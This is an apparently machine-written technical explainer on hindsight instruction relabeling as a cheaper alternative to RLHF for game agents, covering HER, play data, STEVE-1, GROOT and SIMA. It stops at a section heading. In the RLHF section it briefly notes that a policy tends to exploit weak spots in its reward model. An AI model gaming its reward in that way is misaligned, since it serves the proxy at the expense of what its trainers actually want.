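# Hindsight instruction relabeling as a cheaper alternative to RLHF for game agents

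## What is hindsight relabeling, and what would it replace?

Hindsight instruction relabeling is a method for training agents, mostly ones that play video games or control robots, to follow instructions. It starts with recordings of people or agents acting without an assigned task. A person or a program labels each stretch of a recording with an instruction that the behavior happens to fulfill. A model then learns to imitate that behavior when it receives such an instruction. No one has to judge whether one piece of behavior is better than another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn language models into usable chatbots, depends on those judgments, which take time and money to collect. Relabeling may therefore be a cheaper way to train agents that do what people ask.

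### Imitation without instructions

Plain imitation gives a game's designer no way to tell an agent which of its learned behaviors to use. At Microsoft Research, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained an agent on 9,875 hours of recorded matches of Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four console game. On the map they used, players start on a small island and cross it to one of three jump pads, which launch them onto the main island. Players use all three pads, depending on where their opponents are. The agent also used all three. It reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 test runs and favored the middle one, as the human players do. Further training on 300 clean recordings, 100 for each pad, raised the figure to 89% and made its choice of pad more even. But the agent's only input is the picture on the screen, so the designer can't instruct it to take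 the left pad.

Some vocabulary makes the problem more exact. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of what a player or agent saw and did, $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (here a video frame) and $a_t$ the action (here buttons and joystick positions). A *policy* is the trained model that chooses the next action. *Behavioral cloning* trains a policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, to predict the recorded actions by minimizing

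$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}).$$

The loss is low when the policy assigns high probability to the player's next action. If half the players who start from a given spot head for the middle pad, the policy with the lowest loss also heads there half the time. As Jelley and colleagues point out, it also reproduces the habits of beginners and malicious players.

An *instruction-conditioned policy* also takes an instruction $l$ as input and is written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$. The instruction can be text or an *embedding*, a vector that represents a text, image or video clip so that similar content has nearby vectors. Training this policy requires trajectories paired with instructions, but raw play doesn't include instructions.

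Relabeling makes the pairs afterwards. Say a player in Minecraft wanders across a field, chops down a tree and then digs a hole, all unprompted. Cut the recording where the tree comes down. The stretch before the cut becomes an example of "chop a tree" and the stretch after it an example of "dig a hole". Training then proceeds by behavioral cloning as before, with the label as an extra input. From an open field a player might do either thing, so the frames alone leave the next actions uncertain. The label removes part of that uncertainty, and a policy that makes use of it gets a lower loss. That is the whole pressure toward obedience. (The wandering goes into the tree example too, as part of what the policy learns to do when someone asks for a tree.)

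### From failed attempts to instructions

Hindsight relabeling comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to collect more reward, a number that the environment returns. Often the only reward comes from finishing the task, which an untrained agent almost never does. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates a remedy with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further right, so the algorithm can store the attempt a second time, with the goal moved to where the puck went, and count it as a success.

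A toy problem shows how much relabeling can help. The agent faces a row of $n$ zeros and ones, flips one digit per step, and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows, so the agent will practically never see any reward except −1. A standard algorithm solved the problem with up to 13 digits, and adding relabeling raised that to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues then had a simulated robot arm push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Their algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none without it. They also tried simple hand-made rewards based on the object's distance from the target, but these failed on every task, with or without relabeling.

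The trick needs a function $\phi$ that returns, for any state $s$, a goal which that state satisfies. For the robot arm this is trivial, since the goal is a position and $\phi$ reads off where the object is. *GCHR* (2025), a later method that still builds on hindsight relabeling, gives the set of goals available for relabeling at step $t$ of a trajectory of length $T$ as

$$\mathcal{G}_t = \{\phi(s_{t'}) : t \le t' \le T\},$$

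which is to say anything the agent reached from that moment on. In the 2017 experiments, goals drawn from later in the same attempt worked best.

When goals are written in language, no ready-made $\phi$ turns a state into a sentence. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, had the agent learn one. Whenever the agent succeeded, the final state and the instruction became a training pair for a second network, which then wrote new instructions for the failures. In a small grid world with commands such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", this labeler reached 78% accuracy, and the agent did nearly as well as one with perfect labels. The same algorithm without relabeling stayed close to random. Even when Cideron and colleagues corrupted each attribute in an instruction with a probability of 50%, the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. But that world was one room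 with ten objects, so the 80% figure is not a safe estimate for a modern video game.

Sentences also differ from positions because many sentences can describe the same behavior. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has picked up a banana, which fulfills both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". Whoever writes the labels decides which of these requests the agent will learn to understand.

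The other change was to drop reinforcement learning. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, asked people to steer a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons, and to do whatever they were curious about. The result is *play data*. It is cheap because the operator never has to reset the scene or mark where one task ends and the next begins. It is also varied: in the same collection time, play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as demonstrations of 18 set tasks did. Any short window of play shows how to get from its first frame to its last. Lynch and colleagues therefore took the last frame, $s_g$, as the goal and trained the policy by behavioral cloning on the actions in between:

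$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, s_g),$$

where $\kappa$ is the length of the window, about one second in their experiments. There is no reward here and no failure to rescue, since every window succeeds at reaching its own end.

A policy of this kind needs an image of the desired result, which users seldom have. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, showed untrained annotators random windows of play data and asked what instruction they would give to get from the first frame to the last. Less than 1% of the data was labeled this way. The rest used the final frame as the goal, and a single policy learned from both, with images and sentences mapped into a shared embedding space. Given free-form text instructions for 18 tasks, it succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a policy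 cloned from 100 expert demonstrations of each task with similar written labels. Some of that gap comes from the larger amount of play data, but the policy trained on play still succeeded 47.1% of the time when its play data was cut to the size of the demonstration set.

This is already the form of hindsight instruction relabeling used by game agents such as STEVE-1, which plays Minecraft, and SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for many 3D games. Lynch and Sermanet acknowledge that their method "lacks a mechanism for autonomous policy improvement". The policy imitates the people in the recordings, and nothing in the training pushes it to do a task better than they did.

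### How RLHF works

RLHF has such a mechanism, and it began with games and simulated robots several years before chatbots made it famous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on Atari games and simulated locomotion without access to the game's score.

The process starts when the system picks two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long. A person indicates which is better, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them. These judgments are the *preference data*.

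Next comes the *reward model*, a network $r$ that assigns a score to any trajectory. Nobody has given it scores to copy, only comparisons, so training needs a link between the two. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_A$ to trajectory $\tau_B$ at

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_A)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

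Elo ratings in chess rest on the same logic, with the difference between two players' points predicting who wins. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred trajectory in each pair and $\tau_l$ for the rejected one, that means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(\tau_w,\, \tau_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_w) - r(\tau_l)\big).$$

If the model scores both trajectories equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred trajectory scores 2 points higher, its predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has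 no meaning by itself.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its score under the reward model, which stands in for the score of the game. The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy under this pressure tends to find its weak spots. Christiano and colleagues countered this by collecting new comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model kept up with whatever the policy had begun to do. In language models a common safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, maximized, in the main part of their objective,

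$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \,\right],$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ the model's response, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

The 2017 experiments took modest human effort, with contractors needing three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours for each task. But that feedback covered only one task at a time, and an agent that is to follow thousands of different instructions needs reliable judgments for all of them. However, RLHF has an advantage that relabeling cannot match, because its judges only have to recognize a behavior. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, whereas relabeling can attach the word "backflip" only to a recording in which somebody did one.

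### Responding to instructions and meeting preferences

"Alignment" covers two jobs that are easy to confuse: making an agent follow instructions, and making it do so in the way people prefer. The first means that the agent digs when told to "dig a hole" and chops when told to "chop a tree". The second might mean that it digs the hole with a shovel and stays out of the neighbor's wheat. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar distinction for language models between explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm.

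An agent can meet a designer's preference without being able to follow instructions. Jelley and colleagues later applied RLHF to their Bleeding Edge agent, with a program in place of the human judge, to make it head for one chosen jump pad. Because the agent takes no instructions, a designer who wants it to head for a different pad has to repeat that stage of training.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 in two stages, supervised instruction tuning and then RLHF. In the first, the model learned to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, they collected rankings of the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model and ran reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the final model's answers to those of the instruction-tuned model 73% of the time. According to Lambert, instruction tuning gives the model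 the basic ability to respond in a question-and-answer format, and RLHF shapes the responses into what people like. But a rater may prefer an answer because it follows the instruction more exactly or because it is better written, so RLHF affects both, and we can't tell how much of the 73% preference comes from each.

Relabeling takes the place of supervised instruction tuning. It uses the same type of loss and also produces a policy that follows instructions. However, the contractors saw a prompt first and then tried to answer it well. Relabeled play gets its instruction afterward, so the player may never have had the labeled task in mind, let alone tried to do it well. Lambert counts it among the strengths of RLHF that it also shows a model which responses are bad. Relabeled data has no such negative examples, because each stretch of play is labeled with what it achieved and so counts as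 a success, however clumsy.

So relabeling should go a long way toward producing agents that respond to instructions. It is less clear how well it can teach preferences, but it could help in two ways. The recorded players may already behave as people would like, in which case an agent that imitates them learns to do the same. A label can also specify how to do a task ("dig a hole without breaking the fence"), which turns a preference into an instruction. However, in 2023 many people working on language models believed that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and Lambert considers the evidence against that view obvious by now. Relabeling may likewise prove insufficient for game agents. STEVE-1 and SIMA mostly provide evidence about responding to instructions. For preferences, the most informative experiments are those in which researchers added preference data to an agent that could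 already imitate.

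## How can an agent learn to follow instructions from play that nobody described?

Lynch and Sermanet's robot policy still learned partly from instructions that annotators had written. In 2023, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues trained the policy in *STEVE-1* without any written instructions. STEVE-1 plays Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials from a world of blocks and turn them into tools and buildings. Its only input from the game is the pixels on the screen, and it controls the mouse and keyboard as a human player does. The policy learns from hindsight labels that a program computes from gameplay video. A small second model converts a typed instruction into a label of the same kind.

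### VPT and MineCLIP

STEVE-1 gets most of its abilities from two earlier models. One is OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), which learned by behavioral cloning from 70,000 hours of internet Minecraft videos. Behavioral cloning needs the player's actions, which these videos don't include, so OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. It then trained a separate network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. If the view has just swung left, for example, the player moved the mouse left. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the network's accuracy above 95%. OpenAI added the inferred actions to the internet videos to create trajectories that VPT could imitate.

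VPT takes no instructions and mostly runs around exploring. OpenAI trained a version with text input, but it tended to ignore the text.

The other model, MineCLIP, matches video to language. It was trained on Minecraft videos from the internet, paired with transcripts. One part of MineCLIP turns 16 consecutive frames (0.8 seconds of play) into an embedding, and another part does the same for text. Training pulls a clip's embedding toward the embedding of the words that went with it and away from the embeddings of words from other clips, so a clip of someone chopping a tree ends up near the phrase "chop a tree". STEVE-1 uses MineCLIP without training it further.

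### Packed hindsight relabeling

Someone relabeling a recording of a player who chops a tree and then digs a hole would normally have to notice when the tree came down and write "chop a tree". Lifshitz and colleagues instead use a program that cuts the recording at random moments and labels each segment with the MineCLIP embedding of its last 16 frames.

The program starts at the beginning of a stretch of play and jumps ahead by a random number of steps, between 15 and 200, which is 0.75 to 10 seconds. The moment where it lands becomes a goal. It jumps again from there, and continues until it has passed the end. Every step then receives the embedding of the next goal ahead of it. In symbols, if the goals lie at steps $i_1 < i_2 < \dots$ and $z_i$ is the embedding of the clip that ends at step $i$, the label for step $t$ is

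$$g_t = z_{i_j} \quad \text{for } i_{j-1} < t \le i_j.$$

Take a trajectory of only ten steps, with shorter jumps and clips to match, and suppose that the jumps land on steps 3, 7 and 10:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | $z_3$ | $z_3$ | $z_3$ | $z_7$ | $z_7$ | $z_7$ | $z_7$ | $z_{10}$ | $z_{10}$ | $z_{10}$ |

The actions at steps 1 to 3 led to what the screen shows at step 3, so they become an example of how to reach that screen. The label changes at step 4, although the player may not have noticed anything special then.

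"Packed" hindsight relabeling puts several goals into one training sequence, where the ordinary version would use only one. Lifshitz and colleagues trained on stretches of 640 steps, or 32 seconds, which contain about six goals on average. Because the policy has a memory of earlier frames, it has to learn to switch goals mid-episode, as it will need to do when a user types a new instruction.

The change to VPT itself is small. VPT first turns each frame into a vector $x_t$ and then passes a series of these vectors to a transformer, which predicts the next action. STEVE-1 adds the goal to the frame,

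$$x_t \;\rightarrow\; x_t + W g_t + b,$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The loss is the one for behavioral cloning, with the labels as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; g_1,\dots,g_t)\big].$$

Many of these random goals are meaningless, since a cut may fall while the player is turning a corner. Lifshitz and colleagues accepted this because the method is simple and covers everything players do without favoring any of it. The length of the jumps matters more. They compared maximum jumps of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps and got the best results at around 200. With longer jumps, many of the actions in a stretch have little to do with where it ends. But a 200-step limit means the policy never trains on a goal more than ten seconds away.

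The training data came to 54 million frames, about a month of nonstop play. OpenAI's contractors supplied 39 million of them. The contractors had 10 to 20 minutes to build a house or obtain a diamond pickaxe, so their recordings are not play data in the strict sense. But nobody had noted what they were doing from moment to moment, and the program didn't use their assignments.

The other 15 million frames came from VPT agents playing on their own. Lifshitz and colleagues deliberately made this play erratic by switching between two agents about every 50 seconds on average and turning the agent to face a random direction about every 38 seconds. They wanted more examples of an agent abruptly changing tasks, which they think makes the trained policy easier to steer. A likely reason is that the label tells the policy more after a sudden switch, when the last few seconds no longer show what the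 agent is doing, than it does in smooth human play, when they usually do.

### From a sentence to a goal

The resulting policy accepts clips as instructions. A user can show it 16 frames of someone chopping a tree, and MineCLIP turns them into a goal. Text needs another step. MineCLIP can embed the sentence "chop a tree", but that embedding only lies near those of matching clips, and the policy has learned from clips alone. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the *prior*, to produce a plausible clip embedding $z$ for a given text $y$. The full agent combines the two models:

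$$p(\tau \mid y) = p(z \mid y)\; p(\tau \mid z).$$

The prior chooses what the result should look like, and the policy produces a trajectory that leads there.

One sentence fits many clips (trees differ, and so does the light), so the prior should be able to give more than one answer. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network that generates varied outputs from random numbers. During training, an encoder $q$ compresses the embedding of a real clip into a short code $c$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the clip's embedding from $c$ and the text embedding $z_y$. In the usual notation for such networks, the loss is

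$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(c \mid z, z_y)\,\|\,p(c)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\phi(z \mid c, z_y)\big]\Big].$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard bell curve $p(c)$, and $\beta = 0.001$ gives it a small weight. The second term is low when the decoder rebuilds the clip's embedding well. Because the codes roughly follow the bell curve, the agent can later draw a random code from the curve, combine it with a typed instruction and get a suitable goal without a clip.

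This is the only stage that needs descriptions of play. People spent a few hours writing instructions for 2,000 clips of 16 frames each, 27 minutes of video in total. The language model GPT-3.5 generated another 8,000 instructions. For each of the 10,000 instructions, a program then found the five recorded clips that MineCLIP placed closest to it. This added 50,000 automatic clip-instruction pairs to the 2,000 made by hand.

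Many of the clips in the automatic pairs showed a player hitting a block but not yet breaking it. When Lifshitz and colleagues used such a clip as a goal, the agent avoided breaking blocks. This behavior correctly matched the goal, because the clip showed an unbroken block. They fixed the problem by taking each clip eight steps later.

The agent's knowledge of language comes mostly from MineCLIP rather than the prior. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, and retrained the prior, the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, though it did slightly worse on all tasks. Those words were in MineCLIP's training data. The researchers also tried omitting the prior and using text embeddings as the policy's goals in place of some or all of the clip embeddings. Both variants performed worse than clip embeddings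 with the prior.

### Classifier-free guidance

Training on goals was not enough to make the policy pursue them. Like OpenAI's text version of VPT, it often did what it would have done without any instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed a remedy from image generators called *classifier-free guidance*. During training they blank out the goal 10% of the time, so that one network learns to predict actions both with a goal and without. During play the agent makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

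$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o, g) - \lambda\, f(o) = f(o,g) + \lambda\,\big[f(o,g) - f(o)\big].$$

A logit is the raw score that the network gives an action before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here $f(o,g)$ stands for the scores with the goal and $f(o)$ for the scores without it. The formula adds $\lambda$ times the difference between them to the scores with the goal, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves the policy unchanged.

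An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the agent stands in front of a tree and can either walk on or attack it. Without a goal, walking scores 3 and attacking scores 1, so the agent attacks 12% of the time. With the goal "chop a tree", the scores become 2.8 and 1.4, and it still attacks only 20% of the time. With the same goal and $\lambda = 6$, the scores become 1.6 and 3.8, and it attacks 90% of the time.

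With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood on request as it did with $\lambda = 0$. Performance peaked at a $\lambda$ between 5 and 7 and fell at higher values. Most of what STEVE-1 gathers on request therefore depends on an adjustment made after training, which suggests that the relabeled data ties the policy only weakly to its goals. Guidance made little difference to how far the agent traveled, presumably because VPT explores anyway.

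### What STEVE-1 can do

Lifshitz and colleagues tested eleven short tasks, such as chopping a tree, swimming and opening the inventory, with ten runs of 2.5 minutes for each prompt. Given the matching text, STEVE-1 collected 75 times more dirt, 4.9 times more wood and 22 times more seeds than VPT without instructions, and traveled 4.3 times farther. The dirt figure is so large because VPT hardly ever collects dirt unprompted. OpenAI's text version of VPT is a fairer comparison. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times more dirt, 4.4 times more wood and 8.1 times more seeds than that agent, although OpenAI's runs were twice as long.

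Two tasks that take several steps, building a tower and crafting wooden planks, bring the suite to 13, and Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 "robustly" completes 12. "Robustly" is generous, given the success rates they found when they watched videos of the eleven short tasks, this time with clips as prompts, and judged success by eye. The agent succeeded in all ten runs on six tasks: digging, getting dirt, looking at the sky, chopping a tree, exploring and opening the inventory. Its success rate was 80% for swimming, 70% for breaking leaves, 50% for collecting seeds, 40% for going underwater and 20% for breaking a flower.

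The same review also recorded the agent's other actions. With the seed clip as its goal, it dug a hole in all ten runs and picked up dirt in nine. With the clip of the sky, it also opened the inventory every time. Some of this extra behavior is harmless, since an agent that chops down a tree will often break leaves on the way. But a player who asks for seeds hasn't asked for a hole. Lifshitz and colleagues describe a related error in which the agent sees a clip of someone punching a cow and punches the nearest animal, whatever it is. They noticed fewer such errors in models trained on more data.

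The wording of an instruction affects the agent more than it would a human player. The prompt "get dirt" yielded 9.2 blocks of dirt on average, while "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" yielded 26.7. Similar lists of near-synonyms yielded 1.6 times more wood and 3.3 times more seeds. Video clips often worked better than text, perhaps because the prior loses part of the text's meaning or because a short sentence specifies less than a video.

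The ten-second limit shows in tasks with several stages. When STEVE-1 received only a clip of someone building a tower or making planks, its success rate was close to zero. It did much better when Lifshitz and colleagues split the task up themselves, first showing a clip of dirt collection and then, after a fixed number of steps, the clip of the tower. With this *prompt chaining*, it built a tower in 50% of runs, and it made planks in 70% when the clip of wood collection came first. The person does the planning, and the policy only has to carry out each part. STEVE-1 could not obtain a diamond, build a house or craft a boat.

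More training data helped some tasks more than others. Seed collection and travel distance stopped improving after 20 million frames, while wood and dirt collection stayed flat until 60 million frames and then rose quickly. Performance on the chained tasks improved steadily. Lifshitz and colleagues expected larger models and datasets to do better, but the largest run in this comparison used 100 million frames, so the results provide little evidence of how much more performance would improve.

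### How much came from earlier training?

Relabeling took about 1% as much computation as VPT's original training and cost around $60. Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that most of the agent's skill came from VPT, and tested this by repeating the relabeling and training from different starting weights. An agent that started from random weights learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees, while all the agents that started from versions of VPT could.

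*CrafterDojo* (2025) reports the same pattern in Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. Its agent follows the STEVE-1 recipe, and a separate planner gives it subgoals one at a time. In 100 runs starting from random weights, the agent made an iron pickaxe once and never made an iron sword or found a diamond. When it started from a model that had already learned from varied play, it made the pickaxe in 44% of runs, made the sword in 46% and found a diamond in 7%. These rates fell to 11%, 6% and 0% when the starting model had been trained only on gathering, so the content of the earlier play mattered too. In both games, relabeling mostly gives a user access to skills that the model already has.

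One version of VPT learned from rewards as well as imitation. The original model imitated internet videos. OpenAI then trained a second version on footage of the early game, again by behavioral cloning. A third version went through reinforcement learning, with rewards carefully designed to lead it toward diamonds. Of the starting weights that Lifshitz and colleagues tried, the reward-trained ones gave the best results, especially for chopping trees and crafting.

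Later papers disagree about which version of VPT became STEVE-1. *MineDreamer*, a 2024 paper on another Minecraft agent, names the reward-trained weights, while Cai and colleagues name the early-game version, which was trained only by imitation. *MineDreamer* is probably right, because it would be odd to pass over the weights that did best in the comparison. If so, part of STEVE-1's advantage comes from rewards. The VPT agent that collected 4.9 times less wood than STEVE-1 was the early-game version, and *MineDreamer* notes that the reward-trained version collects more wood than the others even without instructions. Cai and colleagues observe that the reward-trained version starts looking for trees wherever they place it, because wood is the first step toward getting a diamond. They also found that it had lost most skills not needed to get one.

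Rewards also influenced the released model through its training data, whichever weights it started from. Of the five VPT agents that generated the extra 15 million frames, two were trained with reinforcement learning. Lifshitz and colleagues never paired those two in one episode. If they chose among the other pairs with equal probability, the reward-trained agents produced about a third of the generated frames, or 9% of the whole dataset.

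So STEVE-1 was built partly with rewards, but the relabeling stage used none. Relabeling also produced agents that could chop trees when it started from versions of VPT trained only by imitation. Rewards improved the skills that relabeling then let a user control. These rewards came from a program that tracked progress in the game, so no one had to compare pairs of clips as in RLHF.

### GROOT: a whole video as the goal

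Cai and colleagues' agent, GROOT, is better evidence that relabeling can work without rewards. Apart from a standard image network for processing frames, it learned from scratch, using all 2,000 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. STEVE-1 had failed at trees when trained from scratch, but it used a different network and a dataset only about a third as long. GROOT uses neither VPT nor MineCLIP, and it takes its instructions as videos of someone doing the task, not as text.

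Cai and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in STEVE-1's goals, which show only how a stretch of play ends. They point out that a picture of a finished house doesn't show how to build it. GROOT's goal instead summarizes a whole clip of 128 frames, about six seconds. Since no existing model produced suitable embeddings, GROOT has to learn its own while it learns to play.

Their starting point is a prediction problem. A player stands in a meadow with an axe, facing a tree. To predict the next frames of the recording, one needs to know how the game works and whether the player intends to chop the tree or walk past it. A good summary of the goal is whatever fills that second gap. If $s_{0:t}$ stands for the frames so far, $s_{t+1:T}$ for the rest of the clip and $g$ for the goal, then

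$$\log p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{0:t}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim q}\big[\log p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{0:t}, g)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid s_{0:T})\,\|\,p(g \mid s_{0:t})\big).$$

Here $q$ is an encoder that watches the whole clip and turns it into $g$. The first term on the right is high when $g$ helps to predict what happens next. The game's rules determine what each action leads to, and training can't change them, so all that remains to learn is which action the player will take. That turns the first term into behavioral cloning, and GROOT minimizes

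$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{0:t}, g) + 0.01 \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid s_{0:T})\,\|\,p(g \mid s_{0:t})\big)\Big].$$

This is hindsight relabeling again, with each clip serving as its own label. The risk is that the encoder could store the player's exact route in $g$, and the policy would then learn to replay that route instead of learning the skill. The second term discourages this by penalizing anything in $g$ that a second encoder, which sees only the earlier frames, could not predict. With the penalty, GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as without it. The penalty made no clear difference to shooting a bow, which hardly depends on the surroundings.

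Cai and colleagues compared agents on 30 tasks, from collecting wood to building a snow golem. They recorded human players doing each task, then gave GROOT the first 128 frames of the most relevant recording and STEVE-1 the 16 frames that best captured the task. Ten players made 1,500 pairwise comparisons between videos of the agents' attempts. RLHF collects the same kind of judgment, but Cai and colleagues used it only to rank finished agents. GROOT's Elo rating was 150 points higher than the better STEVE-1 version's, which corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons. Both agents remained far below human players.

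GROOT led by a wide margin in building and tool use, where the order of steps matters. It built a snow golem, which requires stacking two blocks of snow and a carved pumpkin, in 60% of attempts. STEVE-1 with clips was better at crafting. Cai and colleagues suggest that crafting is so common in the recordings that a picture of the result is enough to trigger the right behavior.

Cai and colleagues also tested the two agents on finding diamonds, which lie deep underground. Both agents received one clip of digging down and another of mining horizontally. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs (16%) and STEVE-1 in none. This difference alone is weak evidence, but the agents also behaved differently in the recordings. GROOT stayed at the right depth for a long time, while STEVE-1 soon descended to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and got stuck there, whichever clips the researchers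 tried.

GROOT also needed some guidance. It mixed aimless wandering into certain tasks, so Cai and colleagues computed a second prediction from a clip of a player traveling freely and subtracted part of it, using STEVE-1's formula. A $\lambda$ of about 1.5 was enough, compared with roughly 6.5 for STEVE-1. They suspect STEVE-1 needs more because VPT first learned to play without any goals.

A user of GROOT has to find or record a suitable video for every request, and the choice of video affects what the agent does. A clip of someone chopping an oak beside a river shows the tree, the tool, the player's route and the water, and GROOT is trained without text that could indicate which of these matters to the user. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GROOT's goals may not match what people mean by a video, and propose supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to reduce the mismatch.

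## What did SIMA gain from players describing their own recordings?

Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) learned from instructions in ordinary English across many games, whereas STEVE-1's policy learned from labels that a program computed and only played Minecraft. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained SIMA on commercial games such as Valheim, a Viking survival game, and No Man's Sky, in which players fly between planets, and on simpler worlds designed for research. SIMA sees the screen, reads an instruction such as "collect carbon" and controls the keyboard and mouse. Only some of its training instructions came from hindsight relabeling, so its results can't be credited to that method alone.

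### Two ways to collect instructions

According to Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), part of SIMA's data came from individual players who played freely, then rewatched what they had done and recorded instructions that would have led to it. This is manual hindsight relabeling. Players who annotate their own recordings may still remember what they were trying to do, whereas the annotators in Lynch and Sermanet's robot experiments were outsiders who had only the video.

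The rest of the gameplay came from pairs of people. A *setter* watched the game and gave live instructions, and a *solver* carried them out. This *setter-solver data* is not hindsight relabeling, because the instruction comes before the behavior and causes it.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group had developed the protocol for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), for which it recorded 610,608 episodes in a virtual playroom full of toys and household objects. The setter received a general prompt, such as to have the other player lift something, then looked around the room and typed a specific request. Setters took an average of 26 seconds to think of a request, and solvers took another 28 seconds to carry it out. The protocol therefore occupies two people, and the solver spends almost half the time waiting. But it let the researchers choose how often each kind of request appeared,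 using 24 basic prompts with up to ten variations. Free play gives them less control, because if players seldom open a certain menu, few recordings will show it, whatever the annotators write.

The group also said it began with imitation because it wanted an agent that already behaved sensibly before people spent time rating it. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. Judges could compare failures instead, but the group expected progress to stall early on. On this view, imitation is a starting point for RLHF more than a replacement for it.

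Both protocols produce a recording paired with an instruction, so SIMA could train on a mixture of the two. Abi Raad and colleagues filtered out poor recordings and gave more weight to the data that seemed most useful. They don't report how much of the data came from each protocol.

### How SIMA learned

SIMA builds on two existing models, one that matches details of images to text and one that predicts video. Abi Raad and colleagues trained both further on their own data. New networks combine these models' results with the instruction and a memory of earlier frames, then output the next eight actions together.

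SIMA learns by behavioral cloning, mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. As with STEVE-1, the user has to break longer tasks into steps. The network also learns to predict whether the agent has completed its goal, as an auxiliary task. Because commercial games don't pause while the agent computes, the network learns to predict actions that come slightly after the frames it has seen.

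SIMA uses classifier-free guidance when it plays, but it seems to depend on this less than STEVE-1 does. In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without guidance but still far better than an agent trained without language. Without guidance, STEVE-1 gathered far less of what it was asked for. One possible reason is that SIMA's labels describe stretches of play that a person found meaningful, while many of STEVE-1's goals come from arbitrary moments. Another is that setters' instructions determined what solvers did next. Abi Raad and colleagues tested neither explanation, and the two agents faced different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

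### How well SIMA followed instructions

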